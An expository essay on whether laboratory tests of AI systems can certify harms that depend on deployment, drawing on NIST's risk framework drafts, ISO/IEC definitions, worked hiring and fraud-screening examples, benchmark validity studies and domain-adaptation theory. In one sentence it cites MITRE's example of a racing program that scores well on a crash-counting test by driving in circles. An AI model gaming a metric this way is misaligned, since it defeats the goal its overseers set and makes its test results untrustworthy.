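# Whether laboratory tests of AI trustworthiness can certify harms that depend on deployment

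## What is tested, what is certified and what the question asks

Developers usually test artificial intelligence (AI) systems before release, checking how often a system errs on a fixed set of examples, whether it gives the same answer to the same input, and how it holds up under overload or attack. Regulators, buyers and courts also want to know whether the system will lead an employer to discriminate, expose someone's private records or let an intruder in. Those harms depend on the system, who runs it, whom it affects, what data it receives and what actions it can take. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call tests before release valuable but add that developers run most of them in controlled environments, which cannot account for real-world dynamics. People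 in AI governance dispute whether results from such environments can nonetheless certify a system against harms that arise in use. They disagree partly about evidence, but a good part of the dispute is over words, since people use "system", "audit" and above all "certify" in several senses.

### Models, systems and deployments

A model is the program at the core of an AI product. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes it as the component of an AI system that turns inputs into outputs by computation, statistics or machine learning. A system is the thing a customer can operate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one or more models together with other parts, such as a chat window. Deployment means putting a system into operational use, and each separate instance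 of that use is also called a deployment. One model can be part of many systems, and one system can have many deployments.

The distinction matters because faults can enter at any of these levels. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that models are usually part of a chain that runs from data collection through computing infrastructure to the decisions people make. A failure may start in the data or in the connections between parts, where a model's score on a standard test does not reveal it.

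A hypothetical vendor sells a tool for scoring job applicants. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 100 based on a CV and a questionnaire. The system adds an upload form, a database and a screen that ranks the applicants. A hospital, a warehouse company and a bank all buy the same version.

| | Hospital | Warehouse company | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Ward nurse | Order picker | Graduate trainee |
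| Qualified applicants a year | 300 | 8,000 | 1,500 |
| Use of the score | A recruiter sees it beside the application | Software rejects everyone below 50 | Staff interview the 60 highest scorers |
| Human review | Of every application | None before rejection | Only of those interviewed |
| What the tool can reach | Applications | Applications and outgoing email | Applications and staff records |

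There is one model here and one system, but there are three deployments.

### Risk and harm

In NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), risk combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. A harm is a negative consequence for individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment. The people harmed need not be users of the system. For example, a rejected picker never opens the scoring tool. A hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm, such as a low score for a capable nurse. If the nurse loses the job because of that score, the job loss is the harm.

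Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two can lie. Suppose the vendor runs the tool on 1,000 stored applications from people whom experts judged qualified, and the tool scores 100 of them below 50. The error rate, *e*, is 10 percent. For an employer with a cut-off at 50, the expected number of qualified people it wrongly rejects in a year is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*),

where *N* is the number of qualified applicants and *c* is the share of mistaken low scores that a reviewer catches. If the hospital's recruiter treats a score below 50 as a reason for doubt but catches nine mistakes in ten, the hospital wrongly turns away 300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3 people. The warehouse company has no reviewer, so *c* is zero and the figure is 800.

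The vendor measured only one of the three terms, and only on its own stored applications. If many of the warehouse's applicants write in a second language, and the tool handles such writing badly, *e* could be 20 percent there and the company would reject 1,600 qualified people. The formula is no use for the bank, which has no cut-off at 50. The bank interviews 60 people, so at least 1,440 qualified applicants will miss out however good the tool is. A qualified applicant's chance of an interview depends on how the tool orders names near the top of the list, and the vendor's 10 percent figure gives very little information about that.

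None of this addresses how severe the harm is. Being turned away by one employer may do less harm to a nurse who might have another offer within the week than to a picker in a town with a single large warehouse.

### What the vendor can measure

Before the sale, the vendor can measure the tool's error rate on stored applications, both overall and for each group of applicants the vendor can identify. It can submit the same application twice and compare the scores, or change only the name on a CV and see whether the score changes. It can also test whether hiding a sentence in a CV raises the score, and whether sending in thousands of applications at once slows the service down. These properties are laboratory-measurable, meaning that anyone with the tool and the same materials could repeat the measurements. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, call such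 results outputs and distinguish them from outcomes, which are the effects a deployment has on people and institutions over time.

Other facts exist only at each employer: who will apply, what cut-off the employer will choose, how the recruiter works, which staff can open the records, and how, if at all, a rejected applicant can complain. These facts make up the context of use, and they are absent from the vendor's laboratory. Some do not exist even at the employer on the day of the sale. The warehouse company may not yet have picked its cut-off, and a recruiter who reads every application closely in January may be skimming them by June.

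The boundary is not fixed, however. With the warehouse company's permission, the vendor could run the tool on last year's applications to that company and try several cut-offs before anyone switches it on. This would still be a laboratory test, but it would include much more of the deployment. The vendor also has more data than the hospital. With 300 qualified applicants a year, the hospital could wait a long time before it could distinguish a small difference in error rates between two groups from chance, whereas a vendor with many thousands of stored applications could find it in an afternoon.

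So neither party has all the evidence. According to NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a proposed standard on AI testing, a model's developer knows the model well but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the requirements and the context but lacks the developer's technical insight. If the vendor in the example had sold only through a reseller, it might not know that one of its customers rejects people automatically.

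### Words for checking

Engineers make the same division between verification and validation. Verification checks that a product meets its specification, while validation checks that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. NIST takes both definitions from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management, and adds that validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's needs. The vendor can verify that its tool ignores the date-of-birth field and returns a score within two seconds, but validating the tool for one bank does not validate it for hospitals in general.

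A product can pass verification and fail validation, because the specification may be wrong for the buyer. For example, the vendor might have built the tool to pick out people likely to stay in a job for a year, when the hospital needs people who are safe on a ward. In the European Commission's online text of the EU AI Act, *Article 3* also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose.

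An evaluation is any method of gathering evidence about a system's behaviour or effects. A test is an evaluation that uses a fixed, repeatable procedure to measure something the tester has specified in advance. An audit is a systematic check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, with a report to someone who relies on it. A certificate is an assessor's formal statement that a named object meets stated requirements within a stated scope. Monitoring is the measurement, continuously or from time to time, of a system and its effects after it has gone into use.

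The field uses these terms more loosely than this. NTIA reserves "audit" for independent evaluations, and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) instead uses "audit" only for checks of the technology, and "assurance" for checks of technology and process together. The meaning of "verification" varies too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use it for confirming any specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it spent on training. NIST was still inviting comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation in August 2026, when it announced the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). A buyer who hears that someone has "audited" or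 "verified" a tool therefore knows little until the seller explains who checked what, and against which criteria.

The certificate, unlike the rest, is a signed statement about evidence. The procedure behind it is often called conformity assessment. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, this is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements for such systems, and the outside bodies that carry it out may test, certify and inspect. What a certificate covers depends on its object and scope. An assessor might certify that version 3.1 of the scoring tool has an error rate below 12 percent on a reference set of applications in English. That statement could be true without covering any of the three deployments, because it leaves out the cut-off, the reviewer and the applicants.

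### Three meanings of "certify"

The least demanding meaning of "certify" is "predict". A test certifies in this sense if its result gives good reason to expect more or less of a harm. From the vendor's 10 percent, the warehouse company can expect about 800 wrongful rejections a year. Even if the true number were 1,000, the forecast would still help with planning or with choosing between two vendors whose tools differ widely. Prediction comes in degrees, and NIST warns those who receive evaluation results that many findings will be probabilistic and that results hold for a limited time. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rely on this meaning when they propose independent certificates as a market signal, because buyers who cannot tell a trustworthy system from an imitation will discount every seller's claims. They ask for certificates based on evidence of outcomes because such a signal is only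 as useful as the forecast behind it.

Guaranteeing a limit on harm is much harder. A guarantee sets an upper limit for every use within its scope, and a single deployment above that limit refutes it. Statistics can provide something similar. If the vendor sees 100 low scores among 1,000 qualified applicants, it can state with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 12 percent. But this limit applies only to applicants who resemble a random draw from the population behind the stored applications. Testing another 100,000 applications from the same source would bring the limit close to that population's true rate, but would reveal nothing about the warehouse's applicants if they differ. The limit also applies to low scores, while the harm comes from rejections. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program satisfies its specification, would avoid the sampling problem,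 but NIST considers it generally out of reach for large models.

The vendor could instead guarantee a limit only for employers whose recruiters read every application. The guarantee would then depend on a condition that the employer has to maintain and that cannot be tested before the sale. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that each audit finding state its assumptions and lapse when an important one fails, because a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit may mislead within days or weeks.

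The third meaning of "certify" is to settle the matter for an institution. A regulator might allow a product onto the market because it has a certificate, or a court might accept the certificate as proof that an employer took reasonable care. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to help companies show reasonable care before any harm occurs and to provide supporting evidence in court, though they describe the standards of care for the most capable AI systems as unsettled. A legal rule decides the outcome in these cases, and the test's accuracy matters only as far as that rule provides. For example, a legislature could make a weak test conclusive, or a judge could give little weight to an excellent test because it addressed a different question from the one before the court. NTIA accordingly treats evaluations as inputs to accountability and leaves the consequences to regulators,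 courts and the market.

An answer under one of these meanings does not carry over to the others. A test may forecast a harm well without guaranteeing any limit on it, and a certificate may satisfy a regulator while forecasting rather little. Answers also do not carry over from one harm to another. The vendor's overload test probably predicts quite well whether the service will slow down for the warehouse company, because 5,000 simultaneous applications put much the same load on the vendor's servers whoever sends them. But discrimination depends on who applies and what recruiters do with the scores, and the chance of a break-in depends partly on an attacker, who may study the vendor's published tests and try something the tests left out.

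## How the standard risk frameworks divide trustworthiness

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build, buy or use AI. Its first draft, in March 2022, came close to giving buyers separate lists of the properties that a laboratory can settle and those that it cannot. NIST sorted the qualities of a trustworthy system partly by whether an automated process could measure them. It removed the sorting five months later, so the current framework does not draw a clean line between technical and social properties.

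### The classes in the 2022 draft

The scheme goes back to NIST's discussion paper *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021). NIST argued there that automatable processes can measure the risks connected with accuracy, reliability, robustness and security without much human input. Engineers could then, at least in principle, develop measures that work in every field of use, write the required values into a specification and manage the risks as they would in other engineering. If that were right, a hospital and a bank could rely on the same test of the same tool. NIST thought fairness and accountability, however, depended too much on context for anyone to measure them consistently across fields. Privacy was already hard to place, since NIST gave it as an example of a broad societal value and then, a few pages later, listed it with safety and explainability as a "socio-technical" attribute.

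The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) divided trustworthiness into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. The technical characteristics were accuracy, reliability, robustness and "resilience or ML [machine learning] security". NIST grouped these because designers and developers directly control the factors behind them, and because standard evaluation criteria may measure them. The socio-technical characteristics were explainability (a description of how the system arrives at its output), interpretability (what the output means for the user's purpose), privacy, safety and the management of bias. These concern how people use and perceive a system. NIST said they require significant human input and no automated process can measure them yet. The guiding principles were fairness, accountability and transparency, which are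 norms that reflect a society's priorities. An organisation would turn these into requirements, but only some would be numerical.

The criteria do not pick out the same properties. The vendor of the scoring tool could count mistaken low scores automatically, but only after experts had read the 1,000 applications and judged the applicants qualified, so measuring a technical characteristic took much human input. Changing the name on every CV and comparing the scores takes a short script and no experts, yet the result is evidence about bias, which NIST had classed as socio-technical.

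Developer control fits no better. NIST defined robustness as low sensitivity to "uncontrollable factors", and resilience as the ability to withstand attacks and unexpected changes in a model's environment or use. The vendor can influence how the tool reacts to such changes but not which ones occur. NIST also wrote in the draft that the accuracy threshold for acceptable risk is highly context-dependent. An automated test could measure the tool's accuracy, but someone who knew the hospital or the warehouse would still have to decide whether it was good enough.

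NIST warned in a box on the draft's first page that its framework is not a checklist and that nobody should use it to certify an AI system. The warning covers only this use of the framework and leaves open whether a test result can support a certificate. The framework describes a process for managing risk and leaves thresholds to companies, industries, communities and regulators, so a system cannot pass or fail it. An assessor who wants requirements to certify against has to find them elsewhere, for instance in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI within an organisation, or in the EU AI Act.

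### Why NIST dropped the split

When NIST asked for comments on the draft, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* that the differences between technical and socio-technical characteristics were "not at all clear-cut". NIST had stressed that people must use judgement to choose the metric and the threshold for socio-technical characteristics. Barrett and colleagues replied that this is true to some degree of everything in the scheme. With the scoring tool, for example, someone has to decide whether to count the qualified people it turns away or the unqualified people it lets through, and how many are too many. The researchers wanted NIST at least to admit the overlap, and suggested that the categories might not be helpful.

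The Responsible AI Institute (2022) had a more practical complaint. While developing a certification programme for AI systems, it had found that assigning each characteristic to a class was harder than it looked. Safety, for example, is a good guiding principle, but it is also possible to test whether a system follows safety standards. The institute suggested that every characteristic might have technical, socio-technical and principle-based methods of evaluation. This is probably the most useful idea in the comments, because it classifies measurements instead of characteristics. For privacy, a script can check whether the scoring tool ever shows one applicant's address to another, but people have to judge whether a bank's recruiters ought to see what an applicant has written about an illness.

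MITRE (2022), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, criticised the technical class itself. NIST had defined accuracy for a model, and MITRE pointed out that a model may be accurate while the system around it is not, because new risks arise when components work together. A system can also score well on every metric and still do the wrong thing if the metrics are poor stand-ins for the goal. For example, a racing program trained not to crash would score very well on a test that counted crashes, but MITRE noted that it may simply drive in circles.

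The consulting firm Avanade objected to calling privacy a characteristic. It argued that privacy is an outcome, because people expect a system to respect their privacy but do not expect the system itself to be private. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which did not want NIST to make policy judgements, complained that even the technical characteristics were generally policy considerations.

Some readers accepted the scheme. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank in Washington, considered the three classes a comprehensive approach. GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, asked NIST to add misuse and abuse to the socio-technical characteristics, which implies that it thought the class was worth having.

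NIST dropped the classes from the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), dated 18 August. In March it had applied its sentence about human judgement only to the socio-technical characteristics, but now it applied the sentence to all the characteristics. This suggests that the Berkeley argument, or one very like it, had persuaded NIST. In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), the same group commended the removal of a "confusing split". However, NIST kept a trace of the split by still singling out bias, fairness, interpretability and privacy as directly connected to social dynamics and human behaviour.

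Under the March scheme, a warehouse company buying a system could use the labels to guess which of the vendor's results might carry over to its own case. If every characteristic is socio-technical, the label no longer helps with that. But the guess could easily have been wrong. Accuracy was first on the list of technical characteristics, yet the vendor's error rate may not hold at the warehouse.

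### The seven characteristics of version 1.0

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) came out in January of that year. In one of its chapters, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a trustworthy system has seven characteristics. It is:

- valid and reliable
- safe for people, property and the environment
- secure against attack, and resilient when something goes wrong
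- transparent and accountable
- explainable and interpretable
- designed to protect privacy
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST calls all seven socio-technical. Accuracy and robustness, which had been technical characteristics in their own right, now count as contributors to validity.

NIST's diagram shows validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics because NIST regards them as necessary for trustworthiness. If the scoring tool cannot tell capable nurses from incapable ones, the hospital should not trust it to rank them, however well it protects their data. But telling them apart is not enough to make the tool trustworthy, because the hospital still has to consider the other characteristics. NIST adds that dealing with the characteristics one at a time will not ensure a trustworthy system, since improving one may damage another. When data are sparse, for example,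 techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which can in turn affect decisions about fairness.

A failed test also doesn't make a tool unsuitable for every purpose. A tool that is useless for ranking nurses may still be good at spotting incomplete application forms.

In its March 2022 draft, NIST warned only that measuring risk early in a system's life may give different results from measuring it later. In the August draft, it added that risks measured in a laboratory or other controlled environment may differ from those that emerge in the real world. In version 1.0, NIST kept this caution but acknowledged in the same sentence that laboratory measurements may yield important insights before deployment.

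"May differ" leaves open both the size and the direction of the difference. A laboratory test can overstate a risk as well as understate it. At the hospital, for example, the vendor's error rate alone would overstate the number of wrongful rejections, because the recruiter catches most of the mistakes. NIST also notes that being unable to measure a risk properly does not mean the risk is either high or low.

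### Measure 2.3 and Measure 2.5

Another chapter, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), covers tasks rather than characteristics and groups them under govern, map, measure and manage. Under measure, NIST expects a good deal from tests before release. In Measure 2.3, an organisation measures a system's performance and demonstrates it "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". In Measure 2.5, it demonstrates that the system to be deployed is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results can be generalised beyond the conditions in which the technology was developed.

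NIST's *Measure*, part of an online playbook that accompanies the framework, describes starker limits. It says that tests confined to fixed data sets and computer simulation do not directly evaluate real-world risks and impacts. They can only predict what might have an impact, based on an approximation of how people will use the system. On this account, such tests can "certify" only in the sense of making a prediction, and they do not support a guarantee that covers every use.

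For Measure 2.3, the playbook recommends checking false positive and false negative rates against the true answers in the deployment context, testing under less than ideal conditions, and listing the differences between the test setting and the deployment. The vendor could run the scoring tool on the warehouse company's past applications and ask experts which applicants were qualified. If the experts worked from clean, typed forms and the company also accepts photographs of handwritten ones, the vendor would list that difference.

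The advice on Measure 2.5 concerns what the tool measures. Developers often cannot observe a quality directly, so they measure a proxy instead. NIST's example is "hireability", which they might judge by whether earlier recruits stayed for a year. They then need to show that the proxy captures the intended quality (construct validity) and that results hold beyond the training conditions (external validity). NIST also suggests logging every attempt to use a system outside its validated range, which is possible only once the system has users.

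The neighbouring tasks use verbs of different strength. Organisations are to demonstrate that a system is valid, reliable and, under Measure 2.6, safe. They need only evaluate its security, resilience and fairness, examine its privacy risk, and document what they find. This division differs from the old split between technical and socio-technical characteristics. Organisations are now to demonstrate safety, which was classed as socio-technical in March 2022, but need only evaluate security, which was classed as technical. It is not clear how much the choice of verbs matters.

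At least one phrase in these tasks seems deliberate. The August draft referred to demonstrating that the "deployed product" is safe. UC Berkeley asked NIST to write "to be deployed" instead, so that nobody would think safety testing could wait until after release, and Version 1.0 uses that phrase.

### The ISO/IEC definitions

NIST took several of the definitions in version 1.0 from *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary (ISO/IEC TS 5723) from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The definitions changed a good deal from the March draft.

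| | NIST, March 2022 | ISO/IEC, July 2022 | NIST's additions in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How correctly a model captures a relationship in its training data | Closeness of results to the true or accepted values | Realistic test sets that represent expected use; attention to people and AI working together |
| Reliability | Whether a model consistently gives the same results, within statistical error | Ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions | A goal for the system's entire lifetime |
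| Robustness | Low sensitivity to uncontrollable factors | Ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances | Limiting harm to people in unexpected settings |
| Resilience | Ability to withstand attacks or unexpected changes (one entry with security) | Ability to keep functions and structure through change, and to degrade gracefully | Return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event |
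| Security | Same entry as resilience | Resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to harm a system | Preventing unauthorised access and use; avoiding, resisting and recovering from attacks |

In March, a tester could have checked accuracy and reliability with only a model and some data. Under the ISO/IEC definition of reliability, "the scoring tool is reliable" is an incomplete statement until someone specifies the length of time and the conditions, which include the mode of operation, the stress on the system and its maintenance. The vendor can specify these, say as twelve months and no more than 5,000 applications at once, and test for exactly that. The result applies to the warehouse company only if the company stays within those conditions.

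Robustness has a similar gap. ISO/IEC adapted its definition from an earlier standard, which defined a robust system as one that maintains its performance under "any" circumstances. ISO/IEC changed "any" to "a variety of". Nobody could test a system under every circumstance, so the change makes it possible to show that a product is robust. But it also lets two vendors call their tools robust after testing them under quite different circumstances.

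NIST now distinguishes resilience from security, as MITRE had requested. MITRE had argued that a system may need to recover from conditions that no attacker caused, and that attacks on machine learning should be discussed separately. NIST now treats resilience as one part of security. If the scoring tool is running normally a minute after a flood of applications, that is evidence of resilience. But the same tool might let a former employee of the bank read its staff records, and the overload test would not detect this.

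ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and it notes that different characteristics matter in different sectors. Its list of characteristics includes privacy but not fairness or bias. It defines privacy as freedom from intrusion into an individual's private life or affairs. This definition describes a condition that a person enjoys and doesn't mention a system, which lends some support to Avanade's complaint. A laboratory can measure product features that help protect this freedom, but not the freedom itself.

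The two bodies distinguish more sharply between product quality and quality in use in their standards on software quality. Product quality, the subject of ISO/IEC 25010, covers properties of the software itself, such as reliability and security. Quality in use covers how well particular people can achieve their goals with the software in a particular setting, and how free they are from risk while doing so. It has had its own standard, ISO/IEC 25019, since 2023. ISO/IEC 25059, which adapts the scheme to AI, classes robustness as part of product quality and the mitigation of societal and ethical risks as part of quality in use.

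The objections that defeated NIST's classes are weak against this division, which depends on whether someone is measuring the product or the results people get from it, not on whether the measurement requires human judgement. The vendor can measure the scoring tool's product quality on its own premises. To measure quality in use for the warehouse company, it would need the company's staff and applicants, or a close imitation of them. The division does not establish how well product quality predicts quality in use, and a certificate for the product would be most useful to the company if the prediction were good.

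### The revision under way

NIST is revising version 1.0 and plans to update the playbook afterwards. NIST notes on its website that the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. One obvious candidate is the category Govern 3, which prioritizes workforce diversity, equity and inclusion in managing AI risk. Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and running models, may be another, although it does not name climate change.

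The passages on laboratory testing mention none of these subjects, so NIST could carry out the instruction in full without changing the caution about controlled environments, Measure 2.3 or Measure 2.5. The instruction might still have an indirect effect. NIST recommends diverse teams partly because their members voice more of their assumptions about what a system is for, which can bring problems to light. If an organisation stopped using diverse teams when NIST removed the wording, it would need another way to discover, for instance, that many of a warehouse's applicants write in a second language.

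Meanwhile, NIST continues to build on the existing framework. In April 2026, the American National Standards Institute's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* reported that NIST was preparing a guide to specific risk management practices for operators in sectors such as energy, water and transport. The ISO/IEC vocabulary may also change, since the British Standards Institution lists it as current but under review.

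## When a laboratory result supports a claim about use

The case against certifying a deployment-dependent harm from a laboratory test has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test measures a system under fixed conditions.
2. The harm depends on both the system and its context of use.
3. At the time of the test, the context is unknown or can still change.
4. The test alone therefore cannot fix the amount of harm.

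The argument needs a further premise, that the harm differs appreciably between the contexts that remain open. Otherwise, a harm might depend on context yet vary so little that one test would work for every context, as the overload test of the scoring tool more or less does. With that premise the argument is valid, but it counts mainly against guarantees that rest on a test result alone. It is a much weaker objection to forecasts, since someone who combines the test result with facts about the context may still be able to work out the harm.

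The second premise has good support from American courts, where judges see a score for how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a tool might come with a guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some percentage if the court uses given thresholds. But judges do not follow the scores consistently. Suppose the tool recommends release for 60 percent of defendants in each of two racial groups. If judges follow every recommendation for one group but detain half of those the tool would release in the other, the release rates are 60 and 30 percent. The guarantee no longer limits the disparity, even though the tool has not changed. The paper concludes that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, and that ascribing it to the tools inside them is a category error. The argument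 against certification needs only the weaker claim that the judge's behaviour affects the result.

### Expected harm across contexts

The argument becomes easier to test when the harm is written as a sum. For a single use of a system, the expected harm is

*H* = Σ *p*(*c*) × *f*(*c*) × *s*(*c*),

where the sum runs over every context *c* in which the use might take place.

| Term | Meaning | What a laboratory can estimate |
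|---|---|---|
| *p*(*c*) | Probability that the use takes place in context *c* | Nothing directly; this takes sales records, usage logs or limits on who may use the system |
| *f*(*c*) | Probability that the system fails there and nobody corrects the failure | The system's share, for contexts the laboratory can imitate; the human share only if the test includes people |
| *s*(*c*) | Severity of an uncorrected failure there | Very little; it depends on the people affected and what they can do about it |

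Expected harm can depend heavily on how often a system is used in each setting. Suppose 99 percent of uses take place in offices, where an uncorrected failure has a probability of 0.01 and a severity of 1 on some agreed scale. The other 1 percent take place where nobody reviews the output, and there the probability is 0.1 and the severity is 50. The office uses contribute 0.0099 to the expected harm and the unreviewed uses contribute 0.05, which is more than four fifths of the total. If the unreviewed share rose to 2 percent, the total would rise from about 0.06 to about 0.11, but every test result would stay the same.

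*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. It defines an agent's trustworthiness as its average performance over the scenarios it will meet in deployment. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, samples from a narrower range of scenarios and tends to miss rare events with serious consequences. In one experiment, the researchers looked for weaknesses in an agent, added safeguards and cut its violations from four to one across 24 scenarios (from 16.7 to 4.2 percent). This is evidence about *f*(*c*) in scenarios the researchers chose, but it doesn't show how often such scenarios arise in a real office.

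### A screening example

Suppose two government agencies use the same classifier to look for fraudulent benefit claims. In the laboratory, it flagged 90 percent of fraudulent claimants (its sensitivity) and cleared 95 percent of honest ones (its specificity). At agency A, reviewers catch 80 percent of the false flags, while agency B automatically stops payments to flagged claimants.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
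|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent claimants | 10,000 (10 percent) | 100 (0.1 percent) |
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 9,000 | 90 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 4,500 | 4,995 |
| False flags that reviewers catch | 3,600 | 0 |
| Honest claimants who lose payments | 900 | 4,995 |

Nearly all of the difference in the last row comes from the reviewers. If agency B had reviewers as good as agency A's, it would wrongly stop payments to 999 people. The rarity of fraud at agency B adds only a few hundred false flags, but it is why fewer than one in fifty flags there are correct, compared with two in three at agency A. Agency B penalises about 55 honest people for every fraudulent one it finds.

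Someone who favours laboratory evidence could fairly cite this example too, because anyone who knew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity needed only two facts about each agency to calculate the harm. Agency B could have done so before switching the classifier on. But the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in use, and agency B's honest claimants may have unusual records that the classifier misreads. The 80 percent figure for reviewers might not hold at agency B either, because reviewers there would find that almost every flag was false and might start to dismiss flags without reading the file. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) says that arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they neglect how people interpret and act on AI output, and it recommends field tests, which observe people using a system in ordinary conditions.

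### Whether the test measures the right thing

A laboratory result can support a claim about use only if the test measures the property the claim is about. This requirement is called construct validity. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, distinguishes several kinds of evidence that researchers look for. For a test of whether the scoring tool recognises good nurses, content validity would require the test to cover the relevant parts of nursing. Convergent evidence would be agreement with other tests of nursing ability, and discriminant evidence would be a lack of agreement with tests of something else, such as fluent writing. Predictive validity concerns whether the scores match how nurses later perform, and ecological validity concerns whether they match how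 the tool behaves on a real ward. Getting the same score twice doesn't establish any of these, because a test can be consistently wrong.

Many benchmarks have weak evidence of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles from leading conferences, each introducing a benchmark for language models. Just over half of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the articles that defined what they measured, 47.8 percent used contested definitions of terms such as harmlessness. A benchmark's source material can also limit what its scores predict. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a good score on its questions would not predict performance on larger numbers.

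Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked whether benchmarks agree with one another. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight that could not rank the models reliably, and compared the rankings on the rest. One of the remaining benchmarks, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias. One BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The models' rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. This matters for buyers because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a commercial model.

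The study also gives some support for repairing benchmarks rather than abandoning them. Benchmarks of reasoning agreed well with one another, although they agreed about as well with benchmarks of knowledge. A benchmark of over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, seemed to measure something distinct. Desai and colleagues also warn that weak agreement among safety benchmarks need not mean bad measurement, since "safety" may cover several different things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) goes further, arguing that psychology's formal models of measurement could give AI tests the predictive power they lack. Those methods might well improve the tests, but even a perfectly valid measure of how the scoring tool treats English applications would cover only applications in English.

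### From one population to another

Even a test that measures the right thing may lack external validity, because its result may not hold in another setting. For error rates, machine-learning researchers have a precise version of the problem. They call the population behind the test data the source and the population in deployment the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the target error of any classifier *h* that belongs to a given family of classifiers. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, it is

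εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + λ.

Here εₜ is the error rate in the target and εₛ is the error rate in the source. The divergence, *d*, measures how much the two populations differ with respect to that family of classifiers. Half of it, ½*d*, is the largest gap between source and target in how often any two classifiers from the family disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in the family achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both populations.

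Estimating each term requires different evidence. The vendor of the scoring tool knows εₛ from its own test. To estimate *d*, it needs applications sent to the warehouse company, but nobody has to judge which applicants were qualified. The vendor can mix these applications with its own and train a program to tell them apart. The more mistakes the program makes, the smaller the estimate of *d*. Calculating this estimate exactly is usually impractical, so Ben-David and colleagues approximate it.

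To estimate λ, the vendor also needs to know which of the warehouse's applicants were qualified, because it can't count a classifier's errors without the right answers. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that quantifying this term usually requires at least some labelled data from the target, meaning examples with correct answers attached. Suppose εₛ is 10 percent and ½*d* is 4 percent. If λ is 3 percent, the tool's error rate at the warehouse is at most 17 percent. If λ is 50 percent, the limit is 64 percent, and the vendor can't tell from its own data which is the case. λ could be large if the same application deserved different answers in the two places. For example, the vendor's experts may have treated long gaps between jobs as a bad sign in nurses, while the warehouse company has found that they make no difference to order pickers.

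*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method can avoid this problem in general without labelled target data or further assumptions. In one of its examples, the cases are evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains every second point, all with the answer "no", and the target contains the points in between, all with the answer "yes". The divergence between source and target is tiny, and no point has two different answers. Yet the best classifier for the source makes no errors there and is wrong about nearly every case in the target. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give another example, in which a classifier fails in the target even though its source error is low and its internal representation of the data matches across the two populations.

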